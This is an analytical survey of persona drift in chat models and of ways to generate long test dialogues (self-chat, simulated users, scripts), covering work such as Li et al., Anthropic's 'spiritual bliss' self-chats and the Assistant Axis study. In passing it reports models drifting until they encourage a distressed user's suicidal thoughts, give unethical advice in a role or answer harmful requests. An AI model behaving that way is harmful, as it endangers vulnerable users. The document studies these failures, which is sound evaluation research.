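# Simulated conversation partners and the generation of long test dialogues

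## What a long test dialogue consists of

Persona drift is a change in a language model's character or instructed behaviour over the course of a conversation. Developers train chatbots to act as polite, helpful assistants, and a business that builds on such a model can add its own instructions, such as to answer only in French or play a museum guide. Researchers who study drift check whether the model still behaves this way after dozens or hundreds of messages.

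In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a model asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat says "I don't have preferences", but after a long programming session it may answer "Python" and give a reason. To check whether length alone caused this, they replaced the session with meaningless filler that had the same number of characters and the same sequence of messages, and the model went back to disclaiming preferences. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, shifted the answers about as much as the real session did. The effect seems to depend more on the kind of material in the conversation than on its particular history.

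A preference for Python is harmless, but the same process can lead to harm. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports a dialogue with a simulated user in distress in which the model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Definitions of drift vary. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes it as the progressive divergence of a model's behaviour from its assigned role. "Progressive" is a strong word, because Ding and colleagues often found that the change was already present at the earliest point they measured and did not grow steadily afterwards. They compare the model's observable answers with its answers in a matched reference conversation, and do not claim that it has a self which changes. The definition at the head of this section leaves both questions open.

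### The parts

To see a chat model's hundredth reply, a tester needs a hundred messages for it to reply to, and a person or a program has to write them. People are the obvious choice, but *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives the usual objections: recruiting them for every test is expensive, and nobody can repeat the comparison exactly. People are also slow. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), people worked with chatbots on mathematics problems and short documents, and seven or eight exchanges took more than twenty minutes on average. At that pace, a hundred exchanges would take one person over four hours. These drawbacks are why there are many substitutes for people.

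The *tested model* is the one whose behaviour researchers measure over the conversation. The *partner* writes the other side, and may be another model, a script, the log of an old conversation or a person. A *turn* is one message. A *round* is one partner message together with the tested model's reply. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which found significant drift within eight rounds, makes this distinction in a footnote. Other papers count differently, so a figure for a dialogue's length means little unless the reader knows what was counted. Dou and colleagues use "turn" for what this report calls a round. The main session in *ContextEcho* has 1,242 turns but 9,643 "agent steps", because a coding agent may run many commands and read their output before it answers the user.

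The tested model has no memory of the conversation apart from the text it receives each time it replies (some products add a separate memory, which complicates matters). That text normally opens with the *system prompt*, a block of instructions that sets the model's role and that users do not usually see. All the turns so far follow. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the model that has to write its $i$-th reply reads the sequence

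$$[s_B, a_1, b_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}, b_{i-1}, a_i]$$

where $s_B$ is its system prompt, the $a$'s are the partner's messages and the $b$'s are its own earlier replies. The *context window* is the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. A dialogue that outgrows it has to lose something.

A *prefix* is the conversation up to a given point, which a researcher gives to a model as context. The model need not have taken part in that conversation. Ding and colleagues gave 23 models prefixes from one recorded session. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) describes generating long dialogues with a model, then adding test items after prefixes taken from them to see how conversation length affects the answers. In both designs, the model treats the replies in the prefix as its own earlier replies.

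### Two writers, one history

A dialogue grows by two draws per round. Dou and colleagues write this out formally, and a slightly simplified version of their notation is enough here. Let $u_t$ be the partner's message in round $t$, $v_t$ the tested model's reply, and $H_{t-1}$ everything the two wrote in earlier rounds. Then

$$u_t \sim P(\cdot \mid c_P, H_{t-1}), \qquad v_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_M, H_{t-1}, u_t).$$

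$P$ is the partner and $M$ is the tested model. Each has its own private context. For the tested model, $c_M$ might be a system prompt, and for the partner, $c_P$ might include a goal, some background and a writing style. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". Language models usually choose their words by weighted chance, so the same history can lead to different replies on different runs. Each round adds both new messages to the history, $H_t = (H_{t-1}, u_t, v_t)$, and the next draw depends on them.

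Multiplying the draws together gives the probability of a whole dialogue of $N$ rounds:

$$\Pr(H_N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(u_t \mid c_P, H_{t-1})\; M(v_t \mid c_M, H_{t-1}, u_t).$$

Half of the factors belong to the partner. Now take some score $f$ for how well a reply fits the persona; for a model under orders to speak French, $f$ could be the probability that the reply is in French. A drift curve plots the average of that score against the round:

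$$D_{M,P}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{H_t \sim (M,P)}\big[f(v_t)\big].$$

The average is taken over dialogues that $M$ and $P$ produce together, so it depends on both. A different partner would send different messages, and $M$ would write different replies, which would stay in the history and affect its later ones. A curve that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 by round eight therefore describes $M$ and $P$ with their prompts, not $M$ alone.

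Many studies replace the partner's message in round $t$ with a standard test question, called a probe, and score the model's answer. Every tested model then gets the same last message, but the history $H_{t-1}$ is still a joint product of the model and its partner. If the prefix is taken from another conversation, the pair that produced it changes again, since its replies may come from a third model.

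In *self-chat*, a copy of the tested model acts as the partner, so $P$ and $M$ are the same model with different prompts. If model A drifts less than model B when each talks to itself, A may be steadier than B, or A may be a partner with whom it is easier to stay steady. We can't tell which from the two curves, because both $P$ and $M$ differ between them.

The partner's influence could in principle still be small, with $D_{M,P}$ nearly the same for every sensible $P$. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, since the space of possible conversations is combinatorially large and depends on what the user does. With only ten plausible partner messages per round, there are a hundred million ways to write the partner's side of eight rounds. Researchers have to measure how much the differences between them matter.

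The clearest measurements come from customer-service tests, in which one model (the "agent") has to solve a customer's problem and another plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and on 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages three runs with a standard deviation a little above three points, so the gap is probably real but not precisely known. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) did the same with a GPT-5.5 agent, 375 tasks and seven simulated customers. Depending on the customer, the mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across all tasks and from 0.588 to 0.886 on the retail tasks, with one run per task.

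However, the choice of model to play the user made little difference to a GPT-5.5 agent's scores in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools and can turn to a user. Across the user models, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points on one measure and 1.4 on another. This may be because a user who mainly supplies missing facts on request has little room to steer the conversation.

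All three works measure task success, so extending them to persona by using the same formula with another $f$ is an analogy. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studies writing style, which is closer to character. It compares how models write when they debate a copy of themselves with how they write when they debate another model, and finds that their style moves towards the partner's by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku  strongly influenced its partners' style, while GPT-4.1 nano readily shifted towards its partners'. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message predicted quite well how assistant-like the next reply would be on their internal measure ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), though they point out that the message itself depends on the conversation before it. These findings suggest that the subscript matters when $f$ measures character.

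### Who writes the other side

Researchers can get partner turns from five sources. An *adaptive partner*'s next message depends on what the tested model has just written. *Frozen turns* are partner messages fixed in advance, either scripted or copied from an earlier conversation.

| Partner | Who writes the turn | Does it adapt? | Can researchers repeat its messages exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-chat | A second copy of the tested model, usually with its own system prompt | Yes | No; only the set-up |
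| Simulated user | A model with a prompt or training to write as a human user would | Yes | No; only the set-up |
| Script | The researchers, or a model they use beforehand | No | Yes |
| Recorded human messages | A person, in an earlier conversation, often with another model | No; they fitted the original replies | Yes |
| Live person | A paid participant or a real user | Yes | No |

No row has a "yes" in both of the last two columns because the tested model's replies vary from run to run, so a partner that responds to them must vary too. A team can let a simulated user write one conversation and then reuse its messages with other models, but the reused messages are fixed and cannot respond to those models' replies.

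According to *TurnFlow* (2026), most earlier tests of multi-turn conversation used fixed prompts, static transcripts or predetermined user paths to make the tests repeatable. In the formula, $P$ then ignores every $v$ in the history. This makes comparisons between models cleaner, since every model faces the same messages. But the curve still depends on the script as well as the model, so another script could give a different curve.

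### From a test result to a claim about users

A typical result is that the score fell by round $N$ of the test. Readers usually care about whether users will encounter this drift. The result supports that conclusion only if six conditions hold. A finding of no drift depends on the same conditions, since a poor simulated partner can hide a change as easily as it can produce one.

1. The partner stayed in role. A simulated user ought to act like a user in round 60 as it did in round 1. If it begins to answer, advise or praise as an assistant would (*role collapse*), the later rounds record how the tested model behaves towards another assistant. Smaller lapses count too. Jain and Sandhu quote a simulated telephone customer who opens by volunteering a name and number, although the instructions were to wait until the agent asked.

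2. The change is not merely adaptation to this partner. *Accommodation* is the tested model's shift towards its partner's style, stance or persona. One example in Li and colleagues pairs a partner whose prompt demands constant joy with a tested model whose prompt demands French. Should the French replies grow more and more joyful, that would be a genuine change in the model's manner, but a gloomy user might never see it.

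3. The partner's messages fit the replies they answer. An adaptive partner can at least manage this. Frozen turns may not: *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives the example of a recorded "yes" or "that one", which stops making sense once the tested model asks a different question or lists its options in another order. A strange reply to a senseless message is weak evidence about character.

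4. The dialogue resembles real sessions. The general name for this concern is *ecological validity*, the extent to which behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in real use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) divides it into the content a model receives, the task it performs and the context of the interaction. Content and task belong here: what people talk about, how they write, how long they stay, when they lose patience. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the same customer-service tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators in order to compare exactly such habits. Success with a simulator shows, strictly, that the agent can handle that simulator, and the same goes for a steady persona.

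5. The tested model saw the context it would see in deployment. Most researchers send text straight to a model through a programming interface (an API). The public uses an app, whose operator may add a system prompt, tools or stored memories, and may cut or summarise old turns when the conversation gets long. In the formula, both $c_M$ and the version of $H_{t-1}$ that reaches the model can differ between the laboratory and the product, even when every visible message is the same.

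6. The researchers sampled enough independent dialogues. $D_{M,P}(t)$ is an average, and one dialogue gives a single draw from it at each round. Fifty rounds of one conversation are not fifty independent observations either, since an odd remark in round 3 stays in the history for the other forty-seven. Li and colleagues accordingly averaged 200 conversations with randomly paired system prompts. More dialogues with the same partner make the estimate for that pair more precise; they add no information about how the tested model would behave with a different one.

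## Letting a model talk to itself

The easiest conversation partner to set up for a language model is a second copy of it. Li and colleagues did this in 2024 for an early measurement of drift. Their models and numbers are now out of date, but the design is worth following step by step because it also shows how self-chat can mix up separate effects.

### Two copies of LLaMA2

Li and colleagues ran two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a chat model from Meta, each with a different system prompt. Copy A played the user, and copy B was the model being tested. In their example, mentioned earlier, A was joyful and B spoke French.

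1. A program picked an opening line at random and sent it to B as A's first message. In the example, A asks for B's take on celebrity culture.
2. B replied, the program passed the reply to A, and the two went on until each had written eight messages.
3. The program went back to each round in turn, took out A's message and put a probe question in its place. In the French example, the probe was "What do you do in London as a tourist?"
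4. B answered the probe, and a few lines of code scored the answer between 0 and 1. Here the score was the probability, according to a language-detection library, that the answer was in French.

If $p_B$ is the probe, B's answer in round $i$ is

$$b'_i \sim M(\cdot \mid s_B, a_1, b_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}, b_{i-1}, p_B),$$

and the code computes $f_B(b'_i)$. Each probe runs on a *fork*, a copy of the conversation that the program discards after the measurement. B's remarks about London therefore never enter the dialogue, where they might remind it of its instructions.

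Li and colleagues wrote 100 prompts, each with its own probe and scoring code, and drew on them for their 200 conversations. The prompts were of five kinds: giving multiple-choice answers, playing a character, keeping to an answer format, remembering certain facts and speaking certain languages. Only the second kind concerns character. The project's code repository is named "persona_drift", but the final version of the paper uses the term "instruction drift". That term is more accurate, since a model that stops answering in French has dropped an instruction but may have kept the same character.

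Over the eight rounds, B gradually stopped following its prompt. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k did better on the same test, though its score also fell, by 10%.

Li and colleagues then asked B the probe question for A's prompt. For the joyful prompt, they asked about B's most disappointing experience and used code to score how positive the answer sounded. Across the 200 conversations, B's answers gradually came to follow A's instructions as well, even though B had never seen A's prompt.

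This second finding complicates the first. A has no instruction about language and would probably write in English, so if B starts to imitate A, it will stop writing in French too. The French score falls in the same way whether B's instruction has lost its influence or B is imitating A.

As a check, Li and colleagues replaced A's system prompt with an empty string, and they concluded that A's instructions did not explain the drift. But A still wrote in LLaMA2's default style, and B could still drift towards it. To find out how much the partner mattered, they would have needed a different partner, or neutral filler of the kind Ding and colleagues later used.

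They proposed a cause inside the model. When a language model writes, it gives each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to one. The share that goes to the system prompt is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s_B|} \alpha_{t,i},$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ while the model writes token $t$. Li and colleagues tracked this share over 12 conversations with the smaller LLaMA2-7B. It stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between one reply and the next. If the model simply spread its attention evenly over a growing text, the share would shrink smoothly, no matter who was writing. The drops came where the partner's messages came in.

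They acknowledge that this was only a correlation, and they went on to intervene by replacing $\pi$ with $\pi^k$ for some $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, for example, a share of 0.25 becomes 0.5. The model then followed its prompt better, but its score on a general-knowledge test fell. Attention therefore probably plays a part. Self-chat can't show whether a person's messages would draw away as much attention as messages from a copy of the model.

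### What two copies do to each other

In 2024, self-chat suited Li and colleagues, who wanted a benchmark that needed no human raters and no paid access to a company's model. Anyone with enough computing power could rerun theirs. Self-chat also spares researchers from choosing a partner model, which would add its own habits to the dialogue. For that reason, Ko and Geiping use self-chat as the baseline for their dialogues between different models.

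Chat models have learned to write the assistant's side of a conversation. When two copies talk, each receives the other's messages as if a user had sent them, so both reply as assistants and there is no user who wants anything. Aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan give an example in the post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026). They connected two copies of GPT-5.2, which drafted a "Growth Contract" as far as version 3.1. Each copy asked the other for the three details it needed to continue (function, domain and constraint), and one finally replied that it couldn't supply any.

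When a model talks to a copy of itself, both have the same habits, so each is likely to take up whatever the other tends to do. A person would change the subject or leave the conversation sooner.

A toy model makes the effect easier to see. Let $x_n$ be the strength of some habit in message $n$, say how mystical the message sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose each reply has a small leaning $b$ of its own and carries over a fraction $a$ of what was in the previous message:

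$$x_{n+1} = b + a\,x_n.$$

If the partner is a person who always writes soberly ($x = 0$), the model's replies stay at $b$ however long the conversation lasts. If the partner is a copy, the level climbs towards $b/(1-a)$. With $b = 0.05$ and $a = 0.9$, the model stays at 0.05 with the person and approaches 0.5 with its copy. With the same $b$ but $a = 0.5$, the copies would approach only 0.1. Real dialogues are messier, but it is useful to separate the model's leaning ($b$) from how readily it goes along with its partner ($a$), because where a self-chat ends up depends on both.

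### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

The hardest case to interpret is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the report released with the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them no task, only prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Kyle Fish, who ran these experiments, recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* (2025) that basically all the conversations followed the same path.

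In 90 to 100% of the dialogues, the copies of the model soon turned to consciousness and their own existence, then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In 200 dialogues of 30 turns each, Anthropic found that "consciousness" appeared in every dialogue, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One dialogue contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

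That emoji also shows how an average can mislead. It was used an average of 15 times per dialogue, or about 3,000 times in all, but roughly nine tenths of those uses came from a single dialogue. The word counts are spread much more evenly across dialogues.

When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation whenever they liked, the copies stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had typically not reached the mysticism, the emoji and the silence. So that final stage seems to require that the models be made to keep talking after they have brought the conversation to a natural close.

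Claude can also reach this state without an open-ended prompt. In automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, it did so within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. Claude began with cryptocurrency mixing and darknet nodes, and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." This is good evidence that the tendency can persist when the topic and partner change, though the evidence would be stronger if the partner had been human. The auditor was presumably a language model, and in another test in the same card Anthropic used an auditor built on Claude.

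Anthropic reports that the state emerged without intentional training. Scott Alexander, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), suggests that it came from training for something else. Anthropic presumably pushed Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, which made it "kind of a hippie", and this slight bias ($b$ in the toy model) accumulated when Claude talked to itself. Ko and Geiping, drawing on an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, give a related account in which developers never fully defined the assistant character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. With no human present, the character settles into whichever manner training reinforced most.

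The conversation can also become monotonous. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?*, an online post, describes how two models talking with no instructions and nothing to add variety usually elaborate on one theme in ever grander language. Its example pairs Claude Sonnet 4 with Kimi K2, another developer's model, so this can happen even when the two speakers are different models.

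A model may not need a second copy to talk to before it makes claims about consciousness. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), single models made similar claims about their inner experience after a prompt told them to keep attending to their own processing. This suggests that some of the talk about consciousness comes from the subject matter rather than the pairing. Lu and colleagues found more drift in conversations where a model reflects on itself, and the copies in Anthropic's sample transcript take up that subject in the first message, where one remarks on meeting another AI model and proposes comparing experiences.

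These explanations are compatible, and the evidence so far doesn't distinguish between them. Anthropic also showed Claude the transcripts, and Claude described the states as positive and joyous. This description doesn't help identify the cause, because a model that writes warmly about nearly everything in these dialogues will probably write warmly about the transcripts too.

### Self-chat since 2025

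Later Claude models end these conversations differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports on 200 dialogues from each of seven models. Opus 4.1 ended in bliss in 32% of its dialogues, but this ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Most dialogues between copies of Sonnet 4.6 (66%) and Opus 4.6 (57%) dwindled to exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview had a new problem, with 55% of its dialogues ending in a coherent but circular discussion of why the copies could not stop.

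In the same summary, consciousness is the main topic of only about 35% of the Opus 4 dialogues, whereas in the 2025 card, 90 to 100% of dialogues touched on such themes. Perhaps the later count allowed only one topic per dialogue. Percentages like these depend heavily on how the transcripts were sorted.

The definition of bliss matters just as much. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five self-chats with each of seven models. Each opened with "Hello!" and lasted 60 messages, nearly four times as many as in the LLaMA2 experiment. A judge model assigned stretches of each dialogue to one of six phases, and the researchers counted the last two, spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression", as bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached bliss within the first half of the dialogue and stayed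 there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

Sonnet 4.5 belongs to the generation in which bliss had supposedly disappeared. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since Sonnet 4.5 was not among the seven models in Anthropic's later test. The summary also defines bliss by capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and counts a collapse into single emoji separately. A judge could easily classify such a collapse as symbolic compression. The judge in this case was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the tested models.

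Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave six of the models a finished dialogue as a prefix, then asked them to fill in surveys from human psychology. After the dialogue, the models rated the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive than they did in a fresh chat. On a second survey, their answers moved towards moral relativism and the view that nature is conscious, and away from mechanistic explanations. To check whether the opening prompt alone could explain this, the researchers tested it without any dialogue, and it changed fewer positions on the second survey. A self-chat can thus change how a model answers questions on other subjects, at least while the dialogue remains in its context.

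After self-chat, every model with room to improve gave more safe responses to harmful requests. The gain was marginal for GPT-4.1 nano, and Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless requests as before. Gains were larger after dialogues that reached bliss, but those dialogues came mostly from different models than the rest, so the comparison is weak evidence that bliss made the difference. With DeepSeek, a dialogue about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed, which suggests that mysticism was not the cause.

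Li and colleagues, working with LLaMA2, gave each copy of the model an instruction and used code to check whether it still obeyed. Newer studies mostly let the copies talk freely and track where the conversation goes, using word counts, judge models and surveys because there is no simple right answer to check against. These dialogues reveal more about a model's character than checking whether it still answers in French, but they are harder to score, and drift can only be judged by comparison with a fresh chat.

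### The model's own tendency, or the loop's?

One reading of these results is that self-chat shows what a model is like when nobody is steering it. Anthropic ran its experiments partly to look for behaviour and preferences that might exist independently of human users. Ko and Geiping make the case most clearly. In their debates, each model's self-chats ended in a distinct region, which they call model-intrinsic. This held when they replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones and when they repeated selected runs. The difference between GPT-5.2, whose copies write contracts when left to themselves, and Claude Opus 4, whose copies say "Namaste", also supports this reading.

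On the second reading, self-chat shows what a closed loop does. Lopez-Sola and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that the bliss state reflects the dynamics of dialogue and not the characteristics of a particular model or prompt, because models reached it from different starting points. This goes too far, since three of their seven models mostly stayed out of it under the same conditions. But the strong form of the first reading is also doubtful. If Claude Opus 4 simply tends towards bliss, it is odd that the copies usually left the conversation before reaching it when they were able to leave.

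Most of these dialogues end when the researchers cut them off, so what looks like an end state may not be one. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* objected that one supposed end state looked like a temporary slip. One copy had claimed that its partner was secretly human, the other had noted this and asked a question, and then the dialogue reached its 30-turn limit.

Conversations with real users give a rough idea of how much self-conversation increases talk of consciousness. Anthropic screened 250,000 transcripts of people using an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found signs of extreme happiness in 1,787. Of these, 3.87% were joyful explorations of consciousness, which is about 70 conversations, or 0.03% of the total. The comparison is loose because Anthropic screened for happiness rather than mysticism and would have missed calmer talk on the subject. Still,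 better counting is unlikely to close the gap between 0.03% and the "90 to 100%" for self-conversation.

In the toy model, the first reading is about $b$ and the second about $1/(1-a)$. A self-chat is good at making a faint leaning visible because feedback amplifies it. If Claude drifts into Buddhism and GPT-5.2 into paperwork under the same conditions, the models differ in some way that is worth checking. But a self-chat cannot show how strong the leaning is in ordinary use, or how soon a user would meet it.

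The same limit applies to Li and colleagues' result. They showed that LLaMA2 could lose its instructions within eight rounds and pick up its partner's, but not that this would happen as quickly with a customer who wanted a museum guide. However, self-chat is the more realistic test for a product in which copies of one model talk to each other for long stretches, as they may in some systems of cooperating agents.

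## Using a model to play the user

In self-chat, neither side has a request for the other. Researchers who want a more ordinary conversation usually prompt a language model to play a human user who has a problem to solve and a certain way of writing. The model being tested then answers as it would in any chat.

### What goes into a simulated user

A short prompt for such a partner might look like this (the example is invented):

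> You are a person chatting with an AI system. Your name is Marta, you teach at a primary school, and you keep bees. You want to know why half your bees have disappeared. If the AI asks about the hive, you can mention that it is two years old and that some large peanut-shaped cells are hanging from the comb. If it asks about anything else, you don't know. Write one or two short sentences at a time and leave out greetings and thanks. Once you have your answer, reply only with the word DONE.

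In round 1, Marta writes "half my bees are gone, what did i do". The tested model replies that the colony may have swarmed and asks whether she has seen anything unusual in the hive. In round 2, she answers "some big peanut shaped things hanging off the comb". The tested model explains that these are queen cells, that the old queen has probably left with half the colony, and that the remaining bees will raise a new one. The program then requests Marta's next message, receives DONE and ends the dialogue.

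The prompt usually contains a role, a persona, a goal, some facts, style rules and a stopping rule, though not every published prompt has all of them. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), the role also includes a rule that the model must never break character or admit to being an AI. Personas mainly add variety, which is why *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, assigns one to every problem.

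The goal is harder to get right. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) point out that a simulated user without a goal can't be steered towards a task, while one whose goal spells out every detail can only repeat the text. They used a one-sentence summary of what the user wants as the goal.

A simulated user also needs rules about which facts to reveal and when. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) includes a prompt for τ-bench, a customer-service test, that requires the simulated customer to give only the information needed for the current step. If the agent asks for an order number that isn't in the customer's instructions, the customer must claim not to remember it. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), one dialogue begins with a question about when "a big game" is on, and the simulated user mentions basketball, Los Angeles, the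 Lakers and October only when the tested model asks for details.

Some simulated users also have a private state. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) stores it separately from the messages that the tested model sees. One version of the simulator in *Controllable User Simulation* updates a record of the user's state after each exchange. The record might note that the user is losing patience.

Some teams check each message before sending it. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, the model that plays the user reviews its own draft for errors, such as claiming to have run new code, which this user cannot do. Gholami and colleagues check drafts for eleven kinds of fault and rewrite the faulty ones. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, human annotators preferred the rewritten message 63.3% of the time, so rewriting helps but often makes no noticeable improvement.

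As in self-chat, the program must swap the roles so that the partner receives the tested model's replies as user messages. To write Marta's second message, the partner receives its instructions, then her line about the missing bees labelled as its own earlier reply, then the tested model's answer labelled as a user message. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) describes this arrangement and uses a separate prompt for the opening message, which has nothing to reply to. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) instead puts the whole conversation into a single prompt, with an instruction to write the next user message.

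Swapping the labels puts the partner in the assistant role, and only the written instructions identify it as Marta. This is probably one reason simulated users sometimes lapse into giving advice.

### The Assistant Axis experiment

Lu and colleagues used models to play the user in the main drift experiment. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal workings can be inspected. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the user. Using three partners made it less likely that the habits of one would explain the result.

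The conversations covered four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussion of AI. Lu and colleagues wrote five personas for each domain, and Kimi K2 produced 20 topics for each persona. That gave 100 dialogues per domain for each pair of models, or 3,600 across all four domains and nine pairs. Each dialogue had up to 15 turns. A turn apparently means a user message and its reply, since each tested model received about 15,000 user messages in 1,200 dialogues, an average of 12.5 per dialogue.

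One coding persona is a Berkeley student with a physics assignment who is anxious because a partner is counting on the result. A therapy persona is a perfectionist graduate student who writes late at night when the therapist isn't available. A philosophy persona is a media artist who treats conversations with language models as "gardening thought-space".

All the partners followed the same style rules. They had to keep most messages to two sentences or fewer, skip the pleasantries and almost never begin with "Got it" or "Perfect". One bad example from Lu and colleagues reported that a demonstration had gone well and thanked the model for saving the student's grade, while a good one just asked "Can you explain why floating point leads to NaNs actually?" The partners were also not supposed to say goodbye. When a subject ran out, they had to move to a related one, and they could end the conversation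 only as a last resort. *PersonaChatBench*, by contrast, lets its simulated users stop whenever a real user would, which is more lifelike but gives a drift study fewer late rounds to measure.

The tested models had no system prompt assigning them a role, so the character they could drift from was the default assistant. To measure this drift, Lu and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity while it answered questions normally and while it played 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. The *Assistant Axis* is the direction from the average activity across roles to the activity of the normal assistant. A reply's position on this axis indicates how assistant-like the model's internal state was as it wrote. In a separate test, models gave harmful answers more often after replies that lay further from the assistant end, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

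The models stayed within their normal assistant range in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations, but they moved far away from it in therapy and philosophy conversations. This happened with all three tested models and all three partners. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because users asked it to adopt particular creative voices. Llama drifted most in philosophy and was steadiest in writing.

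The agreement between partners is the best feature of the design, and self-chat has no equivalent. But the three partners shared one prompt, one set of personas, one set of topics and the stated purpose of "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. A therapy client without that purpose might have moved the models less. A person read every transcript to check that it sounded natural, but Lu and colleagues still doubt that the dialogues fully represent human behaviour and suggest repeating the experiment with people.

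### Drift or a change of subject?

A falling curve can mean that the model is gradually losing its usual character. It can also mean that the user's messages are becoming stranger or more emotional and the model is just matching the tone of each one.

To see what moved the models, Lu and colleagues converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used regression to predict the position of the model's next reply from it. The $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77 mentioned earlier means that the latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in position. The same embeddings accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

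Let $y_t$ be the position of the reply in round $t$, $u_t$ the user's message and $\varepsilon_t$ random noise. If every message pushes the model a little further from where it was, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + h(u_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

and the latest message should help to predict the change $y_t - y_{t-1}$. If the model responds afresh to each message, then

$$y_t = g(u_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t - y_{t-1} = g(u_t) - g(u_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

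Here the change depends on the previous message as much as on the latest one, so the latest message alone predicts it poorly. Suppose the message explains 65% of the position, and the values of $g$ for neighbouring messages correlate at 0.55 because users tend to stay on a subject. The latest message then explains about 10% of the change. A model with no tendency to drift could therefore produce both figures that Lu and colleagues found.

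They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on its previous position. That is plausible, but the regression doesn't prove it. A slow build-up hidden by a lot of noise would also give a low figure for the change in position. The partner's latest message can also reflect the tested model's earlier replies, and the regression attributes that influence to the message. And because the regression covers all four domains, some of its success may come from distinguishing questions about code from questions about consciousness. Running it within each domain, with the previous position as a second predictor, would be a stronger test.

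Another of their dialogues supports the idea that models respond to the current message. Qwen was told to play a broker of inside information, moved away from the assistant end and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it was back in the normal range. When the user then asked for a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, whereas it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions. The return was therefore only partial, and the opening instruction still had some influence.

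The main result counts as drift under the broad definition used here, since the character that the model shows changes over the conversation. But the result doesn't establish that the model becomes less stable as the conversation gets longer. Li and colleagues could separate the two better in their LLaMA2 experiment, because they asked the same probe question after every round. In the Assistant Axis experiment, each reply answers a different message. If a model gives an odd reply in round 12, one would want to know how it would have answered that message in round 1.

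Whether a chatbot's behavior shifts because of a conversation's length or its content may matter less to users. Someone who talks to it about despair for an hour will send the messages that cause the shift either way. Developers, however, would need different remedies. Reminding a model of its role every ten rounds might help with gradual decay, but it would do little about a strong reaction to one kind of message.

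### Models trained to write user messages

The partners in the Assistant Axis experiment were assistants instructed to act like users, whereas Naous and colleagues trained a model to play the user. They started from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336 conversations in English. GPT-4o then wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each one.

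An ordinary chat model learns to write the assistant's reply to a user, but Naous and colleagues trained theirs to write the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far. A conversation with three user messages yields four training examples, one for each message and one in which the correct output is a marker that ends the conversation. The larger of their two models, UserLM-8b, started as a Llama 3 *base model*, which had learned to continue text but not yet to be an assistant. Starting from a base model worked better overall than starting from a finished assistant.

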